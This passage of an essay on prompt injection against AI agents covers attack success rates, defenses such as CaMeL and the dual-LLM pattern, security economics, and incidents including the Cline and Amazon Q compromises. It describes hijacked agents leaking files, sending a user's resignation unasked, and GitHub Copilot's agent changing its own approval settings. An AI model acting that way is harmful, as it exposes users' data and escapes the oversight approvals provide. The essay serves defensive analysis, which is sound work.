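| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Progress within a single test has been fast, though. OpenAI's rate fell by a factor of 18 in one model generation, and Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. The most informative evidence about Google is indirect. PromptArmor says that its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on office tasks, is the only known benchmark on which any attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon have succeeded. PromptArmor has an interest in being the only firm that can break a model, but if its claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon was still vulnerable even though no attack succeeded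 on any other known test.

A low attack success rate is less reassuring when the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give a chance of about 63% that at least one succeeds. At GPT-6 Astra's 0.21%, 100 attempts give 19%, and the attacker needs about 330 for an even chance.

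Real attempts aren't independent, so repetition helps an attacker less than the formula suggests. From Opus 4.6's single-attempt success rate of 17.8%, the formula predicts 86% after ten attempts and almost exactly 100% after 200, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. Repetition still more than quadrupled the success rate, and Anthropic's added safeguards only reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

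An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. If each email had a 0.21% chance of success, sending one to each of 100,000 users would hijack about 210 agents on average, whether or not the attempts were independent. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's figure comes from its own test environments and its own attacker. A scammer who made little effort would succeed less often than that attacker, and someone who had studied the product might succeed more often.

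A vendor with a popular agent should therefore expect attackers to hijack it sometimes, no matter how well the agent is trained. What happens next depends on the design of the software around the model.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The most familiar approach is default-deny permissions, where the agent starts with no access and a user or administrator grants only what the task needs. To summarize the morning's email, Ana's assistant needs to read her inbox, but it doesn't need her cloud drive or the web. With those tools off, the model might still follow the stranger's instruction, but the program would reject its request for the guest list. The check is ordinary code, so clever wording has no effect on it.

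Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this idea into a general rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each of their six patterns gives up some generality:

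- The action-selector pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions but never shows it the results, so there is no untrusted text for it to obey.
- In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted.
- Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model with no dangerous tools, and accepts only a restricted answer, such as yes or no.
- A dual-LLM system has one model that can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads the text but has no tools.
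- Code-then-execute extends the planning idea by having the model write a complete program in advance.
- Context minimization deletes the user's own prompt before the model writes its reply, in case the prompt contained an injection.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. When Ana asks for her summary, a privileged model receives the request but none of her email. It writes a short program that fetches the morning's messages, has them summarized and shows her the result. Conventional software runs the program and passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, and the program has no step that opens the drive or contacts a server.

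A harder case is a request to send the guest list to the caterer, whose address is in an email. This program has to open and send a private file, and a stranger's email could supply a false address. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before every tool call, so a policy can refuse to send private files to an address taken from an email, or ask Ana first. A list of approved servers wouldn't be enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing mail at all, an injected instruction can still send data out in a plausible email.

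CaMeL doesn't stop the stranger from making the summary wrong, because the quarantined model reads the malicious text when it writes the summary. It also can't handle some open-ended requests, which are part of why people buy agents. If Ana says "do whatever the caterer's email asks", the privileged model can't write a plan, because it isn't allowed to read the email that the plan depends on.

### The measured costs

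He and colleagues compared several defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over five fixed attacks. The MELON defense runs the model a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the model still tries to use the same tools.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
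| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 61.9% | 44.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 10.3% | 63.9% | 25.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 37.1% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 64.9% | 57.9% |

With no attack, CaMeL completed 56 of 97 tasks, compared with 60 for the undefended agent. On a second small model, Llama-8B, CaMeL completed one task more than the undefended agent, so the loss is close to the noise level. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also describes CaMeL's loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Under attack the loss is larger, about seven percentage points. With no attack, PromptGuard did not reduce the number of tasks Qwen3-4B completed, but it cut Llama-8B's total from 39 to 31. When PromptGuard flags a message, it discards the whole message, including the parts the user needs.

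PIPETTE appears to beat CaMeL on every measure, but tests with fixed attacks overstate how well a defense works if it has to recognize an attack. Nasr and colleagues got past PromptGuard more than 90% of the time and past MELON up to 95% of the time. Most of CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on recognizing attacks, so its result is more likely to hold up against an attacker who adapts. However, AgentDojo may understate CaMeL's drawbacks in practice. A coding agent often has to read an error message before deciding what to do next, so its steps are hard to plan in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found only one of their six patterns, the dual LLM, suitable for software engineering agents.

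Training can also make an agent less useful, and bad training can reduce its usefulness more than isolation does. When He and colleagues used RL-Hammer's attacks to train Llama-8B to copy prerecorded safe behavior, the number of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 39 to 15 out of 97. Their own method avoided this loss, so the loss depends on the training method.

Several of these defenses also use more computing. MELON runs the model twice, map-reduce needs a separate call for every document, and CaMeL needs extra calls to the quarantined model. CaMeL also needs somebody to write the policies on which data may go where. The inconvenience of default-deny permissions is harder to measure because it depends on the user. Someone who only wants email summaries would hardly notice them, while a developer whose agent installs new software every hour would have to keep granting permissions.

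Human approval has a similar drawback because it interrupts users, but OpenAI has measured some of the benefit. Its models come with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. In simulated workplaces full of ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful mistakes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, which made far fewer mistakes to begin with, the overall rate only fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data exfiltration barely changed (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). OpenAI doesn't give the number of extra prompts alongside these results, so it's unclear from them how often the agent interrupted users.

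Those tests measured an agent's own mistakes, and a hijacked agent is a harder problem. The confirmation policy is text in the model's input, so it relies on the model to follow the right instructions, which an injection disrupts. Having the surrounding program enforce the approval step protects users much better, provided they read the approval prompts and the agent can't change the program's settings. GitHub Copilot's agent could change those settings until Microsoft patched it in August 2025.

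### Is "unsolvable" an excuse?

In a December 2025 post about strengthening its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in VentureBeat). OpenAI had trained an automated attacker against Atlas. One of the attacker's planted emails made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it, but said the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult.

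David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warns, in the post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, that prompt injection may never be prevented as completely. He concludes that developers should design systems to limit the damage when an injection succeeds, and that some uses may be too risky for language models.

*Unstoppable AI as the Business Model*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that the industry uses "unsolvable" as an excuse. It accepts that nobody can reliably detect a malicious instruction, but says that permissions determine whether such an instruction can reach anything important, and that computer security has known how to handle permissions for forty years. The post's main evidence is malware that looked for coding agents on a victim's computer and started them with a vendor-supplied option that turns approvals off. If the approvals had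 been useless, the attackers wouldn't have needed to turn them off. The post also suggests a financial motive, since a company can charge a subscription for detecting attacks but not for a permission setting.

A problem with no complete solution in the model can still have a good solution in a particular product, so the distinction is right, and it applies to OpenAI's statement as well as to the critics' replies. The malware is weaker evidence. It shows that approvals hindered one kind of attacker, who already had a program running on the victim's machine, but not that permissions would contain most injections without making agents much less useful. The suggested motive doesn't fit all the facts, since OpenAI includes its confirmation policy by default, and researchers at Google and IBM helped write the design patterns and published them for anyone to use.

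The argument is most convincing for flaws like Claude's file-upload route, which Anthropic could close with almost no inconvenience to users. It is less convincing for an agent like Antigravity, which appeals to users partly because it works unattended, although even there a fix was possible.

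## Who bears the loss, and how much security a vendor will buy

Claude's file-upload flaw stayed open for months, although fixing it would have barely inconvenienced users. Technical difficulty doesn't explain such a delay. One explanation from the economics of information security is that the company able to prevent a theft often doesn't bear the loss.

Suppose the stranger gets Ana's guest list. Ana loses some privacy, and so do her guests, who may never have heard of the assistant. The vendor loses nothing unless Ana finds out and cancels her subscription. Economists call a loss like this an externality because it falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it.

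### Why British banks had more fraud

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His main example was cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

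Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), attribute the British result to moral hazard, in which people take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. Bank staff knew nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became lazy. The comparison covers only four countries, which also differed in other ways, so it can't prove that the burden of proof caused the difference. But the careless banks spent more, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the result.

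Someone whose agent is hijacked is in much the same position as those British customers. The best evidence of the theft may be a single web request in a log that only the vendor has.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer owners might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect themselves, but were unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. According to *Information Security Economics*, in 2000 Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution and proposed tradable vulnerability credits, like carbon credits. AI agents can harm outsiders in the same way. The email worm that Greshake and colleagues built in 2023 spread to the victim's contacts, who had no say in which assistant the victim used.

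Developers have less incentive to secure their work when a product has many parts. Anderson and Moore imagine a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall. The city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch, so adding families makes it less safe. An agent connected to a dozen MCP servers has a similar problem. An attacker may need only one insecure server, so a developer who secures another server gains little.

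### How much security is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Their model uses these quantities:

- *λ* is the loss in dollars if a breach happens.
- *t* is the probability that someone attacks.
- *L* = *tλ* is the potential loss, already adjusted for the chance that no attack comes.
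- *v* is the vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more.
- *z* is the amount the company spends on extra security.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the company has spent *z*.

With no extra spending, the company expects to lose *vL*. Spending *z* lowers this to *S*(*z*, *v*)*L*, so the company should choose *z* to maximize

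[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The net benefit of security spending is the expected loss it prevents minus what it costs. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar prevents less loss than the one before, so a company should stop when one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The best amount to spend depends on how quickly spending lowers the risk. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions, *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1)*ᵇ* and *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1), where *a* > 0 and *b* ≥ 1 measure how effective the spending is. In both families, the best amount is less than *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss. Even a company that bears the whole loss should accept some risk. The limit assumes that new security has no fixed costs, and Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds for other functions.

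In the second family, very vulnerable information can be so expensive to protect that the best choice is to spend nothing. With *a* = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. A vendor that thinks injections will always succeed against its model could use this reasoning to justify ending training against them. But a permission check might still be worth the money, because it works differently and has its own value of *a*.

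### A vendor that bears 5% of the loss

An invented example shows what happens when the spender bears only part of the loss. It uses the simplest member of the first family, *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1). An attack on an email assistant is certain, and if it succeeds, it will cost everyone affected a total of *L* = $100 million. The assistant's vulnerability is *v* = 0.4, and *a* = 0.00001 per dollar, so the first $100,000 of spending halves the breach probability.

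One more dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss when *avL*/(*az* + 1)² = 1. Rearranging gives the best spend:

*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

Here *avL* is 400, and its square root is 20, so the best level of spending for everyone together is 19/0.00001, or $1.9 million. This reduces the breach probability to 0.4/20, or 2%. The expected loss without any spending was $40 million, so the best level of spending is about 5% of that loss, well under the 37% limit. For this function, the share never exceeds 25%, which it reaches when *avL* = 4.

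A vendor acting only in its own interest replaces *L* with its own share of the loss. If it bears 5%, or $5 million, the square root is about 4.47, so the vendor spends about $347,000 and leaves a breach probability of about 9%.

| Vendor's share of the loss | Vendor spends | Breach probability | Expected loss to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $1.9 million | 2% | $2 million |
| 25% | $900,000 | 4% | $4 million |
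| 5% | $347,000 | 8.9% | $8.9 million |
| 1% | $100,000 | 20% | $20 million |
| 0.25% or less | Nothing | 40% | $40 million |

The vendor that bears 5% of the loss has a sound financial reason not to spend more on security. Raising its spending to $1.9 million would cost another $1.55 million and prevent about $6.9 million of expected loss, but the vendor would save only about $350,000 of that. People like Ana would save the other $6.6 million.

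Nobody knows the real values of *v* and *a* for an AI agent, or what share of the loss its vendor bears. The model also treats the threat as fixed, whereas real attackers prefer products that are popular and easy to attack. And it includes only money spent on security, while much of the cost of securing an agent is sales lost because the agent becomes less useful. Including those lost sales would make the problem worse, because the vendor loses them when an approval prompt annoys customers, while most of the benefit from preventing a theft goes to other people.

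The model doesn't fully explain why vendors leave very cheap fixes undone. In the example, suppose one repair costs $20,000 of engineers' time and removes the flaw completely, preventing $40 million of expected loss. A vendor that bore only 0.05% of that loss would break even on the repair. If Claude's upload flaw was at all like this, either Anthropic expected its own loss to be tiny or nobody there compared the loss with the cost of the repair.

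### What a flaw costs the vendor

A vendor bears some of the loss, because customers can leave and investors can sell their shares. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, found that a software vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when a flaw in its product became public. The fall was larger for severe flaws, for small vendors, for vendors in competitive markets, and when the vendor had no patch ready yet.

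For a company worth $1 trillion, a 0.6% fall in market value is $6 billion, more than almost any repair would cost. If every flaw in an AI agent had that effect, vendors would hardly need another incentive to fix flaws. But the figure is an average from a period when far fewer flaws became public, and investors can't react that strongly to every flaw now. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares when researchers published the flaws of 2025 and early 2026. One AI product is a small part of Google's or Microsoft's business.

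Investors react when a flaw is announced, which may be long after the vendor learns of it. This gives the vendor a reason to have a patch ready by the day of publication, but much less reason to fix a flaw that nobody is about to publish. Microsoft, for example, had a patch ready by publication for a flaw involving GitHub Copilot's settings file.

### Attempts in the wild

The $100 million in the example is hypothetical, and nobody has a good estimate of the real losses from hijacked agents. Public evidence from 2025 and the first half of 2026 shows many attempts but very little confirmed damage.

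In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google searched for phrases typical of injections, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions telling AI systems to go away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and these were mostly crude. Google found no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

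Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but didn't give the starting number. Its search also left out most social media and could not cover private email, which is how the stranger reached Ana. The results are good evidence that criminals weren't planting sophisticated attacks all over the public web, but we can't infer much from them about attacks aimed at particular people.

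*Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, makes the threat sound more advanced. It describes injections as "actively weaponized" and includes a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page, all meant to get an AI reviewer to approve the ad. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a real ad-checking agent.

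The most common aim in Unit 42's detections was making a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 graded severity by the action requested, so a one-line instruction to delete a database, hidden on a small website, counts as critical however unlikely an agent is to obey it.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) shows the steepest trend. The security company's detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and, according to Check Point Research's summary, approached 1% of all observed prompts in May. Long prompts matter because an indirect injection usually arrives inside a long document or web page. Some of the increase may reflect wider use of agents, since Check Point also found that agents' prompts were getting longer as the agents took in more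 outside content. A detection is an attempt that a security product noticed, and most of these attempts probably did no harm.

Check Point also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. Another study confirmed ten real cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys. These counts don't show whether the attacks succeeded. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a similar mix of harmless and malicious injections in findings from Google and the security firm Forcepoint.

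Some of the people using these techniques aren't criminals. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, in which a "Summarize with AI" link also contained an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. A user who clicked the link might get biased recommendations for months, and that harm is hard to put a price on.

### Two incidents with real victims

An attacker got much further with Cline, a coding agent. Cline's maintainers used another AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, where anyone can file one. Each report's title went straight into that agent's input, so a stranger could hijack the agent. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a last unanswered email from Khan on February 7. Khan published the flaw two days later, and the maintainers removed the vulnerable agent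 within about 30 minutes. They also tried to cancel the credentials it had exposed, but deleted the wrong one.

On February 17, someone used the surviving credential to publish a new version of Cline. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that this version also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on the user's computer. Developers downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

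The confirmed damage was unwanted software on an unknown number of computers, at most a few thousand. isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* notes that OpenClaw is not malicious and that Cline reported no access to user data. But somebody exploited a known flaw 47 days after it was first reported. The incident is also a clear externality, because Cline's maintainers ignored the warnings and their users got the unwanted software.

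In July 2025, an attacker added instructions to the source code of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, telling the agent to wipe data, and Amazon shipped them in version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token with overly broad permissions. The malicious code failed to run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. According to SC Media, the attacker told reporters that the code was defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, though not all of those users would have received the bad version.

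Both incidents differ somewhat from Ana's. In the Amazon case, the attacker put the instructions into the product, and in the Cline case, the hijacked agent worked for the vendor. Together they amount to one confirmed case of unwanted software and one near miss, which is little harm for a type of attack that had been publicly known since 2022.

Most flaws in conventional software also go unused. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to the security firm VulnCheck, as Clubic (November 2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. If flaws in agents followed the same pattern, a vendor could leave most of them open without seeing them attacked.

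The comparison is rough because many agent flaws never get a CVE number and so aren't counted, and because one injection technique can work against several products. The percentage also doesn't measure damage, and a single exploited flaw in a popular product can do more harm than thousands that nobody exploits.

### The case for tolerating the risk

With so little confirmed damage, a vendor could argue that it is right to leave some flaws open. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley similarly argued that users who ignore security advice are often being rational, because following it would cost them more than the attacks do. If users spent just one minute a day checking web addresses for phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses.

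The same reasoning applies to human approval. Suppose an agent asks its user for approval five extra times a day, and each request takes five seconds. That takes about two and a half hours a year. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the requests cost about $50 per user, or $50 million a year for a product with a million users. They would have to prevent more than $50 million of losses a year to justify that cost, and no one has published evidence of losses on that scale for any agent. Google could have used this argument to defend letting Antigravity run MCP tools without asking.

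This is a good argument against fixes that waste people's time, but not against fixes that users would hardly notice, such as the one to Claude's upload route. Preventing even a modest loss to users would justify the engineering time.

A few years of small losses are also weak evidence about rare, very large ones. Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss and otherwise does nothing. The average loss is $10 million a year, but there is a 94% chance of no loss in the first three years. A vendor that judged the flaw by its record would probably conclude that it was harmless. Gordon and Loeb deliberately left catastrophic losses out of their model, because a company facing one would want to spend more than the average loss would justify. A small vendor may have an incentive to spend less, since a startup worth $50 million can't lose more than that, even if its customers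 lose $500 million.

Large losses are plausible because so many people run the same software. Anderson and Moore point out that attackers often exploit a flaw in a system many companies use, so the losses come all at once. Check Point describes a campaign called Megalodon that hit more than 5,500 code repositories in one afternoon in 2026 and planted malware in Claude Code and other AI coding tools. The attacker who targeted Cline's users installed a harmless program, but could have delivered malware by the same route.

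A lack of confirmed damage also doesn't mean there wasn't any. Ana would never have noticed the theft, and the log in the Cowork attack would have looked normal to almost anyone. Check Point found a related problem in intrusions where criminals used AI to do the hacking. In most of them, the attackers' own mistakes or the AI company's monitoring revealed the AI's role, rather than anything the victims had in place.

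Thefts that nobody notices also reduce the vendor's share of the loss. If victims discover only one theft in ten, and the vendor pays for half the damage from each of those, it bears 5% of the total. In the worked example, that cut its security spending from $1.9 million to $347,000.

People notice when money leaves their bank accounts or their files disappear, so a huge wave of such attacks through agents would probably have come to light. Theft of documents and passwords is harder to notice, because the victim still has them and may never connect a later fraud with an email that an assistant read months before. Actual losses through mid-2026 were therefore probably low, but higher than publicly reported. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

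A vendor can often change its software within hours once criminals start using a flaw, so waiting until then is reasonable if the attack is easy to spot and the damage is easy to undo. But Cline's maintainers removed their vulnerable agent within half an hour of Khan's post, and the attacker still published the altered version eight days later, using a credential that the flaw had exposed.

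## What buyers can and cannot see

If customers paid extra for secure agents, a vendor would have a reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. But customers would first have to be able to tell which agents are secure. Ana can't tell whether her assistant would send her guest list to a stranger, even though she can judge whether it writes good summaries.

### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained why a market underpays for quality that buyers can't observe. In its example, sellers of used cars know which cars are bad ("lemons"), but buyers don't.

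Some invented prices show how the argument works for agents. Half the agents on sale are secure and worth $100 a seat (a license for one user), and half are insecure and worth $40. A secure agent costs $80 a seat to build, and an insecure one costs $30. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell at a profit. Because they can't, they pay at most the average value, $70. Vendors of secure agents would lose $10 on every seat, so they leave the market or cut back on security. Once buyers realize that only insecure agents are left, they pay no more than $40. Secure agents are no longer sold, even though many buyers would pay $90 a seat for one they knew was secure and vendors would sell it at that price.

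Secure agents can stay on sale here only if buyers believe that at least two-thirds of agents are secure, which raises the average value to $80. A single vendor has little reason to help reach that share. In a market with 20 equal vendors, one that switches from insecure to secure pays an extra $50 a seat but raises the average value by only $3, which its 19 competitors can also charge.

Akerlof showed that a market can even disappear. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p* of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on sale is then *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer. That is less than *p*, and buyers would also overpay at any price above 2, so nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its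 owner.

Anderson used this argument in 2001 to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones, even where vendors compete. Anderson and Moore add that developers get no reward for strengthening their code when most users can't tell good security from bad.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security know as little as buyers. The post cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. This is better evidence that buyers are ignorant than that sellers are, but the objection is partly right about agents. Most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, so the developers didn't know how weak their defenses were either. But a vendor does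 know which flaws researchers have reported to it and which repairs it has postponed. Publishing that information would help buyers, but nobody can publish how well a model actually resists attacks until somebody tests it properly.

### What vendors publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish attack success rates in their system cards. A buyer can use these to check whether a company's new model is harder to hijack than its last one, if the test stayed the same. Comparing the two companies' models is much harder because they report results against different attackers, on different tasks and after different numbers of attempts.

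These rates also measure only the model, not the rest of the product the buyer gets. A low rate for Claude would not have shown that Cowork's network filter let files through to a stranger's account. The published rates have improved quickly, which is not what we would expect from the simplest version of the lemons argument. Vendors may be competing on the part of security that has a public number and neglecting the rest. The cases from 2025 and 2026 fit that explanation but can't confirm it, since AI companies have other reasons to make their models more reliable.

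Most vendors publish much less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. It recorded eight items about safety for each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had agent-specific system cards. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found the same pattern a year earlier, with ample information about what agents could do and little about their safety.

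A blank entry means Staufer and colleagues found nothing public, so the vendor may still have run tests. But the researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company with good results would probably have mentioned them.

Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer could look up the model's system card instead. This helps only a little, because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. In a typical case, HubSpot names the firm that tried to break into Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, but doesn't disclose the method or results.

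Advertising can also steer buyers toward the riskiest uses. Vendors promote coding agents as a way to check unfamiliar code for security problems. In a 2026 brief from the AI Now Institute, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf describe giving this job to agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Instructions planted in the code made the agents run an attacker's commands on the reviewer's computer. Buyers who use an agent to check code they distrust could therefore expose their computers to the attack they are trying to prevent.

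Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work. Their demonstration doesn't establish this, because it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. A reviewer could also run the agent on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing. The demonstration does show that buyers can't assume a product is safe for its advertised use.

### The 11% figure

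*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) rated 100 agents without attacking any of them. The headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) used a figure from that paper to claim that only 11% of agents "survive" a single hostile document, though no one had run such a test.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes the method behind the AI Risk Quadrant, or AIRQ. A chain of AI systems collects public documents about each agent, scores the agent and checks the scores. People then review flagged results and approve the final list. The attack surface score, from 1 to 10, reflects how exposed the agent is to attack. The defense score, from 0 to 15, is the sum of five ratings, each worth up to three points and covering one kind of protection. These two scores sort the agents into four groups.

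| Group | Attack surface | Defense score | Share of agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | Below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Below 7 | 40% |
| Humble Providers | Below 5 | Below 7 | 16% |

Forty-four percent of the agents reached the defense threshold. The 11% are those that also had a large attack surface, so they would not include an agent with few tools and excellent defenses.

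The defense score also depends heavily on documentation. A protection can earn three points only with public proof, two with detailed vendor documentation, and one if the raters have to infer it from the agent's design. An agent that no one has documented or studied can therefore score at most 5, and fails no matter how secure it is. An agent's attack surface score goes up when researchers publish a flaw in it, so a product can look worse because more people have examined it. Adversa AI acknowledges both effects. By the report's count, only 17% of the defense points had public evidence. This may be AIRQ's most useful finding for a buyer, because it measures how much of a vendor's security the buyer would have to take on trust.

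AIRQ's overall score is easier to misread. Adversa AI wants to reward capable agents, so the score multiplies the other two measures by the "blast radius", the damage a hijacked agent could do. When the defense score is exactly 7, the overall score equals the blast radius. Contrary to what a cautious buyer would want, an agent that could do very little damage (2 out of 10) would then be labeled "critical risk", while one that could do a great deal (8 out of 10) would be labeled "minimal risk".

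Adversa AI, an AI security company, led and published the project, according to its launch announcement, *AIRQ* (2026). The company presumably also paid for it. All three lead authors list Adversa AI as an affiliation. The announcement describes the rating as independent, and contributors from NIST, OWASP and Cisco took part, but a security company gains when agents look dangerous. Skeptical readers can at least recalculate the scores from the published formulas.

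### Shared tests and seals

Akerlof expected markets to develop remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licenses. A brand lets customers punish a bad product by leaving, but only if they notice the theft. Brands are also a rough guide to how a company will handle a flaw, since Anthropic handled the flaws in Claude Code and Cowork differently.

A shared test would let buyers compare vendors directly. *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a public competition on Gray Swan's platform, where anyone could try to break 50 simulated agents, such as shopping and email assistants. The agents ran on models from 10 AI companies, and all the models faced the same crowd of human attackers, who could adapt their attacks. But the agents were built for the contest, so the results don't cover the permissions and network settings of products on sale. If the test stays the same for long, vendors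 can also train on it, and their scores will improve faster than their security.

Certification could cover the product as well as the model. A certificate helps buyers only if good products are more likely to have it than bad ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked this for website privacy seals, using data from SiteAdvisor's automated tests for spam after sign-up and spyware in downloads. Among about half a million popular sites, 94.6% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of those without one. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have the seal as trustworthy ones (0.38% against 0.17%).

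TRUSTe collected its fees from the sites it certified, relied mostly on the sites' own descriptions of their practices, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with 284 of 287 sites trustworthy, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Its checks were slow, and it eventually closed to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, the certified sites could still be worse than average. A better objection is that Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, counted spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict. His results show that visitors were wrong to treat the seal as a general sign of safety, but not that TRUSTe broke its own rules.

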